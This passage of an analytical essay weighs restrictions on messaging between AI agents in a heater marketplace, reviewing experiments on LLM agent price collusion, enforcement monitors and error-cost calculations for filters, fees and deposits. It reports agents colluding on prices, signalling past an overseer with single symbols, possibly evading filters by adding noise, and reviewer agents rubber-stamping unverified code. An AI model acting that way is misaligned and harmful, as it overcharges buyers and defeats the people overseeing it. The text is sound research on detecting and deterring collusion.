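The two versions of the simulated market should differ only in the restriction. Both should use the marketplace's actual agents, with the same prompts, tools, memory, costs and demand. In the heater market, the designer could run three tasks in each version.

| Task | Why agents would talk | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer and a manufacturer plan November's stock at fixed prices | To avoid shortages and leftover stock | Planning costs and missed sales |
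| Four retailers set prices for heaters already in their warehouses | Mostly to raise prices, since they have nothing to plan | Prices, number of sales and buyers' losses |
| Retailers order stock and set prices, using one channel for both | For either reason | All of the above |

The planning task shows how much useful coordination a restriction blocks, and the pricing task shows how much collusion it prevents. The combined task mainly tests filters, because a filter that handles the two simple tasks well may fail when agents can hide a price signal in a forecast.

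The designer can also read a sample of messages and count false blocks and missed collusion, but the counts don't measure how much each error matters. Blocking one forecast might cost £5,100, as in the earlier example, while blocking another costs nothing because the manufacturer has already seen the orders.

The pricing task needs a competitive benchmark, and agents with no reason or opportunity to collude have to price close to it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, piloted two simulated markets and could use neither, because new agents did not reliably compete. If agents charge high prices from the start, a high price later is weak evidence about the restriction's effect.

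Agents in the two versions also need the same history. A designer who lets agents talk for a month and then bans messages is testing whether a ban stops existing collusion, and stopping collusion is harder than preventing it. To test this fairly, Cahyono saved each pair's history once collusion had formed, then resumed copies of it under different interventions. Any difference between the copies came from the intervention or from chance, not from how that pair had come to collude.

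### What a ban on messages prevents

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* compares the same market with and without messages between sellers. In each session, five sellers whose metal cost them $80 a lot traded for 30 rounds with five buyers who valued it at $100. Sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten. With messages, they coordinated more, according to a language model that scored their written reasoning. They also asked for more than the competitive price of $90.

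The effect on prices is less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Sellers who could talk earned less in total, $451 a session against $613, probably because they made fewer sales. Dividing each profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades a session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Each missed trade wastes $20, so messages cost buyers and sellers together roughly $700 a session or more, and most of that loss would not show up in prices alone.

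In another set of sessions, sellers still had the channel but were told that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer found blatant collusion, it cut every later message to five characters. The average price was $86.24, slightly below the price with no channel, although some sellers kept signalling with single symbols such as arrows. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that did not keep their margins up, the price rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. A trial should therefore include the kind of pressure that firms put in their prompts.

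A ban on messages does not prevent tacit collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran repeated pricing games in which agents could see past prices but could not send messages. In one set of games, the prompt told two agents to value each round's profit at 95 per cent of the previous round's. These patient agents reached a stable price in all ten runs, on average 22 per cent above the competitive level. Agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price.

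The harm that a ban on messages prevents is therefore the difference between prices with and without messages, which can be much smaller than the full overcharge. The heater market has four retailers, and Keppo and colleagues report that four patient agents priced 11 per cent above the competitive level. But the paper's benchmark, $1.47, is the competitive price for two sellers. Its demand formula gives about $1.33 for four sellers, so the agents priced about 23 per cent above the competitive level.

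If the heater retailers did the same without messages, shoppers would pay about £59. A ban that broke up the £60 floor would then save them about £1 a heater, although the floor is £12 above the competitive price. The percentage comes from one small open model, so the designer would have to remeasure it for the marketplace's own agents.

The mix of agents also affects prices. Prices were only 10 per cent above the competitive level when one agent was patient and the other was not. They stayed fairly close to that level, but never settled, when a language model faced an older kind of learning algorithm. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one made almost no difference. A trial with identical agents could therefore overstate the collusion in a mixed market.

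Hiding a rival's past prices from one agent cut the overcharge from 22 to 7 per cent. With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, the same change left the overcharge at 42 per cent, down from 57, so the designer should repeat the trial when firms change models.

### What an instruction not to collude did

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive price, from five runs of each kind.

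| Pair of agents | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 57% above | 29% below |
| Both short-sighted | 29% below | 30% below |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 36% above | 28% below |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 42% above | 2% below |

The instruction clearly changed what patient agents did. Their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, and five runs are enough to show this because average prices for a given kind of pair varied by only a few cents from run to run.

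The results are not enough to show that the instruction restored competition. The instructed agents sold at close to the $1.00 it cost to supply each unit, well below the competitive price of $1.47. Short-sighted agents did the same without being told anything about collusion. The instruction may have made patient agents behave like short-sighted ones, or it may have made them avoid any price that looked high, and the results fit both explanations.

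The starting price is also a poor measure of collusion. Two sellers maximising their joint profit would have charged about $1.92, but the patient agents charged $2.31. By the paper's demand formula, each earned about $24 a round per 100 potential customers at that price, compared with $22 at the competitive price and $34 at $1.92. The fall from 57 per cent above the competitive price to 29 per cent below it therefore combines an end to collusion with pricing errors in both directions.

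Buyers gained from the low price. Their surplus per 100 potential customers was about $113 at $1.04, compared with $72 at the competitive price and $11 at $2.31. But each seller's profit fell to about $2. That would not cover a real shop's rent, so the shop would have to close or remove the instruction.

A designer could learn more by testing an instructed agent in a market with no rivals, where it can't collude. If it still prices near cost, the instruction is lowering prices for some reason other than preventing collusion. The designer should also test whether the agent refuses to send a supplier a forecast, which these experiments can't show because they involved no messages.

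### Enforced rules and wrongful sanctions

An instruction that works in one market may fail in another. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that each chose how much of two products to make. The firms could not exchange messages, but they could divide the market by each taking one product. Adding a ban on collusion to the prompt cut the share of runs with severe collusion only from 50 to 44 per cent. For GPT-5 Mini, the model that responded strongly in the pricing game, the average collusion score went up.

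Enforcement worked much better. In a third version, software monitored firms for changing output together, keeping it unusually similar, or concentrating on one product. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. The software imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, with a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

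Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but they do not report how many sanctions were imposed on firms that were competing. About 43 of the 90 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, and at least 34 of those included a sanction. The sanctions may have stopped collusion early or punished firms that were never colluding.

Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if the chance of a sanction, *p*, multiplied by its cost, *S*, is at least as large as the profit from colluding, *G*. If firms that compete face a sanction with probability *f*, they gain less by behaving well, and the condition becomes

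(p − f) × S ≥ G

Suppose collusion earns a retailer an extra £1,000 a month, and the marketplace fines colluders £2,500 half the time. The expected fine is £1,250, so colluding is unprofitable. If the marketplace also imposes the same fine on honest retailers 15 per cent of the time, colluding adds only £875 to a retailer's expected fines, so it becomes profitable again.

To measure *f*, the designer can add firms run by a simple program that always competes, for example by choosing the most profitable output given what the rival last produced. Any sanction against two such firms is wrongful. The test should include a cold spell, when honest retailers' orders rise together.

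Another weakness of the collusion score is that it measured the same things the enforcement software monitored, which were how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. The software also sent notices telling firms to diversify, so the improvement may partly reflect firms following that advice. A firm that can make one product more cheaply may even raise its costs by diversifying.

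Total profit fell by 16 per cent, which could reflect lower prices, but the fines may account for some of it. The results do not include consumer surplus, so they do not show how much buyers gained. A trial needs at least one measure of harm that the monitor does not use, such as what buyers pay.

### Allowing information but forbidding side deals

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested rules meant to separate the two kinds of coordination. Four agents ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier in one supply chain. They could post short public messages about orders, stock and forecasts, but the rules forbade side deals involving money and any agreement that hurt end customers. Three small models each played six games, half of which included a fire at the supplier's plant.

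Agents used the message board mostly as intended. A keyword search found shared information in 170 to 207 of each model's 288 messages. The search found no proposals for money deals. A separate search for coordination flagged 13 messages.

This is weak evidence that the rules prevented side deals. Nobody knows how many proposals the keyword search would miss, the game had no way to transfer money, and the agents knew that someone was recording violations. There were also only six games per model. Even if the search missed nothing, finding no side deals in six games is consistent with a true rate as high as 39 per cent of games, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

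The experiment does not show how much the messages helped, either, because every game had a message board. Retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand despite the shared information, but they might have varied even more without it.

Amar's reruns show that results from a few games can be unreliable. In games with the fire, GPT-6 Luna played the same three sequences of customer demand twice, with identical settings and no technical failures. In one pair of games, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. In another pair, the same ratio for the factory rose from 7 to 113.

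Reusing the same demand did little to reduce this noise, because the model's own choices varied and the supply chain amplified that variation. A rough estimate from the six supplier figures in these games is that a trial would need about 60 games with the message board and 60 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that messages halve the ratio. A trial with three of each would often miss even a tenfold effect. Larger samples are affordable with models like these, since Amar's whole pilot cost less than $1 in fees.

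Technical failures can also distort the results. In an early round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as both an order for zero units, which makes coordination look worse, and a broken rule, which makes the agent look dishonest. A trial should count failed calls separately.

### When useful contact leads to collusion

The washing-powder cartel grew out of legitimate talks about the environment, but one case can't show how often this happens. Economists have looked for a pattern in research joint ventures, in which firms share the costs and results of research.

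Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, reasoned that members of a research venture should gain market share if the venture only cuts their costs, but lose it if they collude, because colluding firms hold back output. In US data, they found signs of collusion where direct competitors shared several ventures at once. Ventures between firms that did not compete appeared to make them more efficient.

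Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, studied how firms responded to a 1993 change in US policy that offered cartel members more leniency if they confessed. The change made cartels riskier without making joint research less valuable. Firms became less likely to join research ventures, which suggests that some had been joining partly to collude. In both studies, the evidence of collusion comes from firms' behaviour, since no agreement could be observed.

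Evidence on AI agents is more mixed. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it. In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to its teammates than with only a public channel. If the private channel made no difference, 11 or more models would still show an advantage about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an effect. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which may have helped it even without secrecy.

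The messages themselves looked noticeably more collusive in only two models. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to favour itself, some agents wrote plans to collude but didn't carry them out. A trial that scores only messages can therefore miss collusion in some cases and exaggerate it in others.

Cahyono's experiment shows how a habit of breaking rules can grow out of ordinary work and persist. Two agents checked each other's code, and each had to read the partner's complete test log before accepting the work. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but each message was limited to 200. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so after a few rounds many pairs started accepting work based on a summary. Under a definition based on harm, this is collusion only if they let faulty work through.

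Pairs of the three models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of rounds after learning that the points had stopped. Replacing one agent while the points continued did not solve the problem, because the remaining agent and the newcomer often did the same. Erasing both agents' memories stopped the behaviour in every case.

Removing the message limit also ended the rule-breaking. Once the agents could send complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The limit had helped to cause the rule-breaking by leaving agents unable to do their job as the rules required. Before a marketplace shortens messages or removes fields, it should check that agents can still meet their other obligations.

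These results suggest adding a comparison to the trial in which some retailers' agents plan stock together before setting prices, while others set prices without having worked together. If the first group charges more, the designer has measured a risk that testing planning and pricing separately would miss.

### The missing half

Most experiments on collusion don't measure the useful coordination that a restriction blocks. The pricing and auction experiments are designed so that sellers have nothing useful to tell one another, so silencing them blocks no useful coordination. Supply-chain experiments such as the one by Long and colleagues measure savings from shared data, but they can't measure how much collusion a restriction prevents, because with only one firm at each level there are no rival sellers to collude.

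*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) used a different setting to measure both the harm a restriction prevents and the useful coordination it blocks. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One often needed a change to a file that the other owned, but the reviewer who was supposed to approve such changes was unavailable. The owner could make the change without approval, as a favour, but some favours broke software belonging to an absent third team.

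Removing the agents' shared channel cut the share of tasks with a favour from 86 to 20 per cent, and the share of requesting agents that completed their tasks fell by the same amount. On tasks where the obvious change would harm the absent team, a third of the remaining favours still harmed it, so removing the channel reduced harm mainly by preventing most favours.

In a separate test using only such tasks, Choudhury and colleagues kept the channel and told agents afterwards which of their changes had broken the other team's software. The share of tasks with a harmful favour fell from about 34 to 18 per cent, while the requesting agents' success rate rose from 77.5 to 83.5 per cent. Measuring only harm would not have shown the rise in success.

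Amar plans to add money transfers to MANGO Arena and to run some games without the message board. That would come close to the trial a marketplace needs, but the games would also need competing retailers that set their own prices, so that the same messages could either prevent a shortage or support a cartel.

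## Putting losses and harms into one calculation

A trial like that would produce one set of figures for useful exchanges lost and another for collusion prevented. *Error-cost analysis* puts them in the same units and ranks rules by the total cost of their mistakes plus the cost of applying them. For an anti-collusion restriction, the mistakes are false blocks and missed collusion. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, traces the method to Richard Posner's work in the 1970s and credits Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick with bringing it into mainstream antitrust scholarship in 1979.

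### The threshold for blocking

The calculation applies to a class of exchanges, such as all messages about future stock, and needs four figures:

- *B* is the gain from a legitimate exchange over its next-best route.
- *H* is the harm from a collusive exchange.
- *p* is the share of exchanges in the class that are collusive.
- *q* is the share of *H* that blocking averts.

Blocking an average exchange gives up (1 − p)B and averts pqH. Blocking the whole class therefore pays when

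p > B / (B + qH)

If *B* is £4, *H* is £40 and *q* is 1, the threshold is 4/44, or 9.1 per cent, so blocking is worthwhile if more than one exchange in eleven is collusive. *B* comes from the earlier estimates of lost coordination, while *q* and the accuracy of a filter come from paired trials.

As in the earlier estimates, *B* excludes any gain the parties could still get another way. Suppose a forecast is worth £10 to a retailer and its manufacturer, and a weekly phone call between their staff would give them £6 of that. Blocking the delegates' message then costs them £4. A designer who used the full £10 would set the threshold at 20 per cent and let through too many messages.

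Similarly, *q* is the share of the harm from collusion that the rule prevents. If rivals that cannot exchange messages still get half the overcharge by watching one another's prices, *q* is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. Both *B* and *q* depend on how broad the restriction is. A rule against free text still lets honest and dishonest delegates use the order form, so both values are smaller than under a blanket ban.

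The designer also has to decide what counts as one exchange. Reid and colleagues report that agents told to keep information private routinely give it away while being useful, for example by justifying a decision in a way that reveals a private commitment. The leak builds up over many messages, so if ten harmless-looking messages together reveal a retailer's plans, the calculation should treat the whole conversation as one exchange.

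### Ten thousand exchanges

Suppose a marketplace carries 10,000 exchanges a month and 2 per cent of them are collusive. With *B* at £4, *H* at £40 and *q* at 1, free communication lets through 200 collusive exchanges and costs £8,000. A ban stops 9,800 legitimate exchanges and costs £39,200.

A filter that catches 90 per cent of collusion misses 20 collusive exchanges, which cost £800. If it also blocks 5 per cent of legitimate exchanges, it stops 490 of them, which costs £1,960. The total cost is £2,760.

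Blocking the exchanges this filter flags is right even though only 27 per cent of them are collusive, because that share is well above the threshold of 9.1 per cent. Letting the rest through is also right, since only 0.2 per cent of them are collusive.

The best choice changes with the harm, the filter's accuracy and the share of harm that blocking averts.

| Case | Free communication | Ban | Filter |
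|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = £40, filter catches 90% | £8,000 | £39,200 | £2,760 |
| *H* = £400, filter catches 90% | £80,000 | £39,200 | £9,960 |
| *H* = £400, filter catches 50% | £80,000 | £39,200 | £41,960 |
| *H* = £400, filter catches 50%, *q* = 0.5 | £80,000 | £79,200 | £61,960 |

At £400, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, so a ban becomes better than free communication. The filter is still much cheaper than either.

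That can change if agents learn to evade the filter. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might add noise to their actions or rotate their collusive patterns. If the filter catches only half the collusion, 1.06 per cent of the exchanges it lets through are collusive, which is just above the threshold, so a ban is better. With these figures, the filter has to catch at least 53 per cent of collusion to beat a ban.

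Tacit collusion weakens the case for the ban. When *q* is 0.5, the ban costs £39,200 in lost coordination and still leaves £40,000 of harm. It is only £800 better than free communication, and would be the worst of the three options if *B* were £4.10 instead of £4. The filter leaves £40,000 of harm from the collusion it misses and £20,000 from the collusion it catches, but it blocks far fewer useful exchanges than the ban.

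**A shortcut for comparing filters.** Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion*, proposes judging a prohibition on pricing algorithms by its *likelihood ratio*. This is the chance that it catches a collusive algorithm divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. The filter in the first row has a ratio of 90/5, or 18. It beats free communication if its ratio exceeds

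(1 − p)B / (pqH)

which is 4.9 in the first row. A higher ratio isn't always better, as Harrington notes. A timid filter that caught 10 per cent of collusion and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the rest would have a ratio of 100, but it would cost £7,239.

These figures hold only if the wrongly blocked exchanges are of average value. A filter that flags any message about the future may block the most useful ones. If the 490 wrongly blocked exchanges were worth £40 each, the filter in the first row would cost £20,400, more than twice as much as free communication.

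The figures also leave out messages that delegates never send because they fear sanctions. Baker gives the example of a severe penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody parks there, so no court wrongly convicts a driver, but a doctor who could have stopped to save a life drives on. If delegates withheld 14 per cent of their legitimate exchanges out of such fear, and collusion stayed the same, the filter in the first row would be no better than free communication.

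### Charging for messages or capping them

A marketplace can also limit the number of messages without reading any, by charging a fee for each or by setting a cap. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares these two instruments for any activity a central body wants to control, such as pollution. If the body knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because every cap has a fee that produces the same result.

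Suppose that when delegates send *m* thousand messages a month, the last one is worth £(18 − *m*) to the firms and causes an expected £(2 × *m*) of harm to others. The best volume is 6,000 messages, where both figures are £12. A fee of £12 per message leads firms to send 6,000, and so does a cap at that number. £12 is also the cap's *shadow price*, the most that firms would pay to send one more message.

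A designer can check a cap against its shadow price, which is the amount firms would pay for one more message. If that amount is much more than the harm the message is likely to cause, the cap is too tight. A blanket ban is a cap of zero, and its shadow price here is £18, although the first message would do almost no harm. The marketplace could estimate the shadow price by auctioning a few extra messages, but colluders would bid too, so a high price would not prove that the demand is useful.

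The fee and the cap give different results when the marketplace has to set its rule before it knows what messages are worth. Suppose each message turns out to be worth £3 more or £3 less than expected, with equal probability. The best volume is then 7,000 messages in the first case and 5,000 in the second. With the £12 fee, firms send 9,000 or 3,000, which is 2,000 away from the best volume in either case. A cap of 6,000 is only 1,000 away. On average the cap is better by £4,500 a month.

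If harm rose more slowly, at £(9 + 0.5*m*), the best volumes would be 8,000 and 4,000, and the fee would be better by £2,250. Weitzman's formula for the fee's advantage covers both cases:

σ²(b − d) / (2b²)

Here *b* is how fast the value of a message falls as volume grows, *d* is how fast the harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the shift in value. The cap is better when harm rises faster than value falls.

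A fee compares better with a cap when there are many independent senders, because those with the greatest need can send more. Suppose four equal firms share the market in the first example and each has a separate cap of 1,500 messages. If their needs vary independently, the fee becomes better than the caps by £2,250 a month. If the correlation between their needs exceeds one-third, the caps are better again. A cold spell that affects every heater retailer at once could easily produce that much correlation.

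*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Messages between agents are not perfect substitutes, since a forecast sent to a supplier does less harm than a price hint sent to a rival. Letting firms trade their message allowances could therefore be less efficient than fixing each firm's limit. Trade would also move allowances to whoever pays most, which might be a cartel.

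Fees and caps suit harm that grows gradually with the number of messages, such as the leak of a firm's plans. They do little against a price floor, which can be set with one message. In the heater market, a single post raised the price of every heater sold by £12. Neither a £12 fee nor a cap of 6,000 messages would have prevented it.

Forfeitable deposits charge only senders whose messages are flagged as collusive. Suppose the marketplace takes a deposit with each message, delivers the message, and returns the deposit unless a filter flags the message. If the filter flags 90 per cent of collusive messages and 5 per cent of the rest, an £80 deposit costs a colluder £72 per message on average and an honest sender £4. This deters colluders who gain less than £72 from a message. With a larger deposit, honest senders would stop sending messages, because each would cost them more on average than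 the £4 it is worth.

The £72 limit is *B* multiplied by the filter's likelihood ratio of 18. If agents adapted and the filter caught only half of them, the limit would fall to £40. Four retailers that can each earn an extra £12 per heater on thousands of heaters have much more than that to gain, so a marketplace would need a person to check each flagged message before keeping a large deposit.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested deposits on embodied AI agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Collusion fell sharply as the deposit rose, though models set to produce more random output needed larger deposits. Agents that reported collusion had to put down a separate deposit, because otherwise malicious agents could have accused honest ones without risking anything.

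### Whether false blocks are worse than missed collusion

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that courts should be reluctant to intervene. He reasoned that a cartel a court wrongly spares will eventually fail because its high prices attract new competitors, while a judgment that wrongly condemns a useful practice can stop other firms from using it for decades. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) defends this asymmetry and uses it to argue for a higher standard of proof.

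Baker accepts the method but not the assumption that markets correct themselves so quickly. He cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement ended 80 per cent of them, so many would have lasted longer if left alone. Thomas Lambert, a legal scholar, also thinks Easterbrook was right to minimise the sum of error and decision costs, but doubts that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals.

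The disagreement matters because *H* depends on how long collusion lasts. If a collusive exchange does £40 of harm a year and the arrangement lasts eight years, *H* is £320, ignoring discounting. The threshold then falls from 9.1 to 1.2 per cent. If 2 per cent of exchanges are collusive, a ban now costs less than free communication.

Arrangements between AI agents may not last eight years, since a new model could end one that human managers would have continued. But Easterbrook's other premise is also weaker here, because a marketplace operator can correct a bad filter within days, without waiting for a higher court to overturn a precedent. The operator can do this only if it learns which messages the filter wrongly stopped, so it needs an appeals process and occasional trials with the filter switched off.

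Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, goes further than Baker. US law tolerates tacit collusion between people partly because courts cannot easily tell it from a sensible response to the market, and partly because the only remedies are price controls or limits on publishing prices. Sethi argues that neither reason applies to pricing algorithms, because experts can test how an algorithm responds to rivals, and a court can forbid the collusive feature while leaving the rest of the software in use. On this view, the prohibition has no error costs.

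Testing probably makes errors less common, but the claim of "no error costs" is too strong. In the pricing experiment described earlier, telling agents not to collude drove their prices close to cost, well below the competitive level. A test can also wrongly flag an algorithm that cuts its price for an innocent reason just after a rival does. The designer should still estimate how often the test is wrong and include that in the calculation.

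### Simple rules and case-by-case judgement

The table leaves out the cost of running each rule, which is lowest for a blanket ban. Lambert (2020), in the Cato Institute's *Regulation* magazine, argues that making an antitrust rule more nuanced reduces its errors but raises the cost of deciding each case.

The total should also include the cost of running the filter and checking the exchanges it flags. In the first row of the table, the filter saves £5,240 compared with free communication, so it is worth running only if it costs less than 52p an exchange. A person who identified every false block among the 670 flagged exchanges would save £1,960, so the checks are worth paying for if they cost less than about £2.90 each.

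Fixed rules also become cheaper per case as the number of cases grows. If a rule costs £5,000 to write and test and 1p per case to apply, it becomes cheaper than a human reviewer at £2 a case after about 2,500 cases. It becomes cheaper than an AI reviewer at 5p a case only after 125,000 cases, so cost is a weaker reason to choose a fixed rule than it used to be.

Predictability is a better reason, because a principal has to be able to check that its delegate complies. Harrington makes this argument for a flat prohibition on pricing algorithms with certain properties. An investigator could feed an algorithm different rival prices and see whether it punishes price cuts. A firm could build the same test into its own software and run it regularly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also proposes settling the question in advance, by requiring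 certification before reasoning agents make market decisions.

Harrington argues that if the features that help algorithms collude are the same ones that make them useful, a prohibition will either catch very little or discourage competition. He expects them to differ, because software can learn what customers will pay without rewarding or punishing its rivals. Useful and collusive purposes overlap more in messages, since the same inventory forecast can help keep shelves stocked or warn a rival of a price cut, depending on who reads it. The case for a flat rule is therefore stronger for pricing behaviour than for communication.

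Supporters of a ban also say that it is hard to get around, since agents have no channel in which to disguise collusive messages. This argument is good when a filter performs as badly as the one in the third row. But agents can still signal through prices and timing, which lowers *q*. Idowu and colleagues add that restricting communication can stop an agent from reporting collusion it took part in. A marketplace that imposes a ban should keep a private channel open for such reports.

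### Uncertain shares and rare disasters

Nobody will know *p* precisely, because successful colluders hide, but a range is often enough for the designer to decide. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent and the threshold is 9.1 per cent, a ban on the whole class is wrong for every value in that range.

More information about *p* is valuable when its range includes the threshold. Suppose no filter is available and *H* is £400, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5 per cent, free communication would cost an average of £110,000 a month and a ban £38,900. A designer who knew *p* would allow messages at 0.5 per cent and ban them at 5 per cent, reducing the average cost to £29,000. An audit that revealed *p* would therefore be worth up to £9,900 a month.

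If *p* and *H* rise together, the designer should estimate them jointly, because multiplying their separate averages understates the expected harm. Suppose a market is equally likely to have collusion in 1 per cent of exchanges, with £40 of harm per collusive exchange, or in 3 per cent, with £400. The expected harm in 10,000 exchanges is £62,000, but multiplying the average share by the average harm gives only £44,000.

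Rare disasters are harder to handle because a trial may not include one. Suppose most collusive exchanges do £40 of harm, but one in 200 sets up a cartel that costs £72,000. The average harm is then about £400, ten times the harm of a typical exchange. A trial with 200 collusive exchanges has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cartel. The designer would then estimate *H* at £40 and use the first row of the table when the second or third applied.

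One way to deal with this is to calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to change the decision. With the filter that catches 90 per cent of collusion, a ban is better only if the average *H* exceeds £1,862. If ordinary harm is £40 and a disaster costs £1 million, more than about one collusive exchange in 550 would have to end in disaster for the ban to be better. People who know the market can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can estimate an exact probability.

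Averages also treat one loss of £1 million as no worse than a million losses of £1. A designer who disagrees can give large losses extra weight in *H*. For similar reasons, Weitzman thought planners would often prefer quantity limits, which are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price might bring too few planes, so planners do better to order the number needed, even if that costs more. A hard limit makes sense for messages that could trigger a market crash, but not for routine stock forecasts.

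### Whose gains count

*B* and *H* both depend on how the designer weighs consumers against firms. Suppose a collusive exchange costs buyers £40, of which £36 goes to the sellers as extra profit and £4 is lost because some people don't buy. Suppose also that a legitimate exchange is worth £4, with £1 going to buyers and £3 to firms.

| Whose gains count | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
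| Buyers only | £1 | £40 | 2.4% |
| Everyone, except profits from collusion | £4 | £40 | 9.1% |
| Everyone, including profits from collusion | £4 | £4 | 50% |

Whether profits from collusion are counted can reverse the decision about the filter. If they count in full, the filter in the first row of the earlier table costs £2,040 and free communication costs £800. Blocking the flagged exchanges is then a mistake, because only 27 per cent of them are collusive. If only the effects on buyers count, the filter costs £1,290 and free communication costs £8,000.

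The calculation doesn't determine which weights are right. There is a reasonable case for the middle row, since most people would not count a thief's gain as a benefit of theft. A consumer authority might prefer the top row, but that row gives no value to a manufacturer's savings unless they reach shoppers. The designer should at least publish the chosen weights and apply them to every option. Otherwise a firm can argue for wide permissions by counting its own profits in *B* but only the lost sales in *H*.

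### Designers who do not bear the harm

The person who sets the restriction may use different figures from those that matter to everyone else. Suppose the marketplace receives half of *B* through fees and more trade, but bears only 5 per cent of *H* through lost customers. With *B* at £4 and *H* at £40, its share of each is £2, so its threshold is 50 per cent instead of 9.1 per cent, and it would let the flagged exchanges through. It may even gain from collusion. With a 5 per cent commission, the marketplace earns £2.40 on a £48 heater and £3.00 on a £60 one, so it earns more with the price floor unless sales fall by more than a fifth.

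A compliance department has the opposite bias. If it bears a tenth of *B* and, through fines, all of *H*, its threshold is 1 per cent. It would ban a class of exchanges in which 2 per cent are collusive, even though the benefit lost would be almost five times the harm prevented.

Making the designer liable for the harm would correct some of this, but Reid and colleagues point out that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to hold responsible. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation, so that the team that tunes agents for performance does not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion or applying sanctions. Weitzman observed that the choice between a fee and a cap can depend on who controls each. An agency that can change a fee quickly is more flexible than a legislature, but special interests may influence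 the agency more easily.

An outside body could estimate *B*, *H*, *p* and *q*, and the marketplace could publish the estimates with its rule. Retailers could then challenge a low figure for *B*, and consumer groups a low figure for *H*. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its own losses, so the body should ask for evidence it can check, such as stock records and prices from before and after a restriction.

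## Choosing a narrower restriction than a ban on communication

A marketplace that has estimated *B*, *H*, *p* and *q* can use those estimates to compare narrower rules with a ban. The options below are listed roughly from least to most restrictive. Most marketplaces will need several of them, because a rule that suits a safety warning may not suit a sales forecast.

### Logs, formats and delays

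A *logged open channel* lets delegates write whatever they like but keeps a permanent record of every message. It preserves all useful coordination, including messages that nobody foresaw, and relies on fear of discovery to deter collusion. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the firm to its account but doesn't prove the account is true, and two colluding firms could both leave out a message. The marketplace can prevent this by delivering and logging the messages itself. Delegates can still hide signals in ordinary text or contact each other elsewhere. The log also holds every firm's secrets, so rivals must not be able to read it.

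**Fixed formats** stop more, because a delegate can send only what the fields allow. *MASBench* (2026), a test of cooperating agents, uses a format that keeps some flexibility. Each message contains a line on the sender's position and intended action, a line of evidence, and one short sentence in the agent's own words. Software rejects invented quantities and claims that the evidence doesn't support. A heater marketplace could similarly check claims about current stock against warehouse records, but not claims about next month's plans.

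Agents could collude through the free sentence, and also through the numbers. A retailer could signal a £60 price by forecasting 12,060 heaters. The marketplace could remove that signal by rounding quantities to the nearest hundred, which would barely change the manufacturer's plan. Formats also become outdated. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026), a paper on agents that manage different parts of the internet, warns that agreed formats can be limiting and "ossify quickly".

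**Delay and aggregation** suit information that stays useful after it no longer reveals a firm's next move. A heater maker can still learn from last quarter's average return rate, but a November forecast is useless in December. As explained earlier, delay gives sellers more time to undercut a cartel unnoticed, but it is a weaker safeguard against software. Aggregation may be weaker too, as Mondaq's *best antitrust practices for exchanging competitive information via third parties* warns that machine learning can predict a particular competitor's strategy even from old data aggregated and anonymised by a third party.

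A designer can test for this by giving a capable agent the public data and asking it to predict one firm's next price, then repeating the test with the planned release added. If the predictions improve noticeably, the release needs a longer delay or more contributors. Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the market. A retailer then can't tell whether a rival has cut its price or whether the retailer's own data are incomplete. Delegates that plan deliveries together would suffer from the same confusion, so this measure suits pricing but not logistics.

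### A trusted intermediary

A *trusted intermediary* collects confidential data and releases only an agreed result, such as a demand forecast or the name of a suitable supplier. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, by Yuxin Liu and M. Amin Rahimian, examines when competing firms would agree to use one.

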